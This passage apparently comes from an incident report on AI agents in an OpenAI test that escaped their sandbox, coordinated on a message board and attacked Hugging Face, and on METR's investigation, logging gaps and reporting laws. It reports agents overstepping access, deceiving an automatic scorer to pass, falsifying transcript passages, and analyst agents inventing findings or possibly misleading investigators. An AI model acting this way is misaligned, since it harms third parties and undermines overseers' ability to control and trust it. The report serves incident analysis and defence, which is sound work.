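- **The message board.** OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of entries, so these came to just over 70,000 separate messages and files.
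- **The transcripts.** About 1,300 transcripts recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many contained millions of tokens.

From these records, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

**Timestamps.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. METR considers the estimates reasonably well validated, but 20 is a small sample for more than a thousand long transcripts. Even if all 20 had matched and OpenAI had picked them at random, as many as 14% of the other estimates could be wrong (at 95% confidence). The estimates are good enough to show that activity rose on 11 July, but not to establish which of two agents acted first if they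 acted seconds apart.

**Missing activity.** To estimate how much activity was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of most transcripts were missing, often because a test machine had been reset, so the transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, which would miss an agent that used only some other channel. It had copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained enough control to edit it. METR thinks any important alteration was unlikely but cannot rule it out. It also found the small falsified transcript passages described earlier.

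**Reliance on AI analysts.** Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One analyst agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst described an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's private code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

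The investigators could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This meant they could not rerun the model without a particular message to test whether that message had caused an agent to join in. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's incident response, so METR did not independently check how the two companies made the connection on 20 July.

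### Where the reconstructions disagree

The accounts from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR agree on the main events but differ on some details. Noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline says the agents were running commands with full control of the outside sandbox by 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's list of events puts the first commands on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30, and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. But OpenAI also lists a 03:32 message in which an agent shared instructions for getting in, which fits the earlier time. OpenAI may have lacked a record of the first attempts, but neither company explains the difference.

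They also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. METR, however, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many thought their task was impossible and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them anyway.

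The agents reached five datasets with test solutions, but they could have opened them for either reason. METR's view has better support because METR had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked. It is still not certain, because the reasoning is a self-report and AI analysts selected much of what the investigators read.

### What shared identifiers would have changed

Better identifiers would have helped most inside OpenAI. If each test run had used its own credential and Artifactory had logged it, responders could have listed every run that posted on the message board. They could also have checked whether the runs behind the 27 June alert were the ones that took over Artifactory. METR would have spent less time working out who wrote each message, and a timestamp on every action would have removed the need for estimates.

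Identifiers would not have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders had already linked the alert to the right test and found the message board, but staff judged that the test could continue. At that point, a rule to stop a test after any unauthorised communication between agents would have been more useful. OpenAI has since said it will define such triggers and who may act on them.

Trace context would probably not have connected the two companies' records either. The agents reached Hugging Face through Artifactory, the outside sandbox and several public web services, any of which could have dropped the headers. Agents that wanted to hide could also have removed or forged them. Even a genuine OpenAI trace ID in Hugging Face's logs would not have identified OpenAI, because the ID is a random number and the format does not include the name of the company that issued it.

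A record that the agents could not alter would have been more useful. If OpenAI's network gateway had logged the destination of every outgoing connection, and Artifactory had logged which test run requested it, OpenAI could have searched for connections to Hugging Face after the disclosure of 16 July and found the runs behind them. Both logs would be necessary because the gateway's log alone would show every request as coming from Artifactory. The search would still miss traffic that went first to the outside sandbox, so OpenAI would also have needed to investigate why a test that was supposed to have no internet access was connecting to that sandbox.

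### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations nine days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. Notice can take much longer. In the case of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, notice came on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June.

Because of that delay, investigators might no longer be able to join the records. A service that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted the entries for 18 June almost eight weeks before the notice. The July investigators were somewhat lucky with timing, because they could still collect logs from the outside sandbox and files from the Organization 1 account. Neither company controlled the sandbox or the account, and after 84 days someone could have reset the sandbox or emptied the account.

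### Duties to report and to share

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but mostly to a regulator or to affected people rather than to another company that has the matching records.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
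| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, after a significant incident | National authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
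| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the data, if serious harm is likely | Privacy regulator and affected people | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |

These time limits start when a company learns of an incident or suspects one. OpenAI did not know before 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a deadline for reporting that breach could not have helped it find out. Whether the 84-day gap between access and notice in the Medicare case broke Australian law depends on when the organisation suspected a breach.

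It is also unclear how far these laws cover an incident like the one in July. Most of the events covered by SB 53 involve death or injury. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires evidence of a much higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that qualifies. Whether the data protection laws apply would depend mainly on whether the records that agents read at Hugging Face contained personal data.

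NIS2 comes closest to requiring the information needed to join records across companies. Its 72-hour notification must include *indicators of compromise*, if the organisation has them. These are traces of an attack, such as hostnames, accounts or file hashes, and the two companies matched this kind of information on 20 July. An authority that received the same indicator from two companies could put them in touch, but the directive leaves exchanges between companies voluntary.

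None of the five laws gives one affected company a general right to see another's logs. Police and courts can order a company to hand over records, but they first have to know which company has them. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were involved. Companies may also withhold logs because they can contain customers' data and working credentials, or because they expect a lawsuit and do not want to volunteer evidence. OpenAI hired outside experts to assist its lawyers. In the United States, this arrangement can protect the experts' analysis from disclosure in court, but usually not the underlying logs.

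Companies can share indicators without sharing whole logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only two credentials, one hostname and one account name to recognise that they were investigating the same incident. They could have compared hashes of the credentials instead, because the credentials are too long and random to guess. Hashing would protect hostnames and account names less because they are easier to guess.
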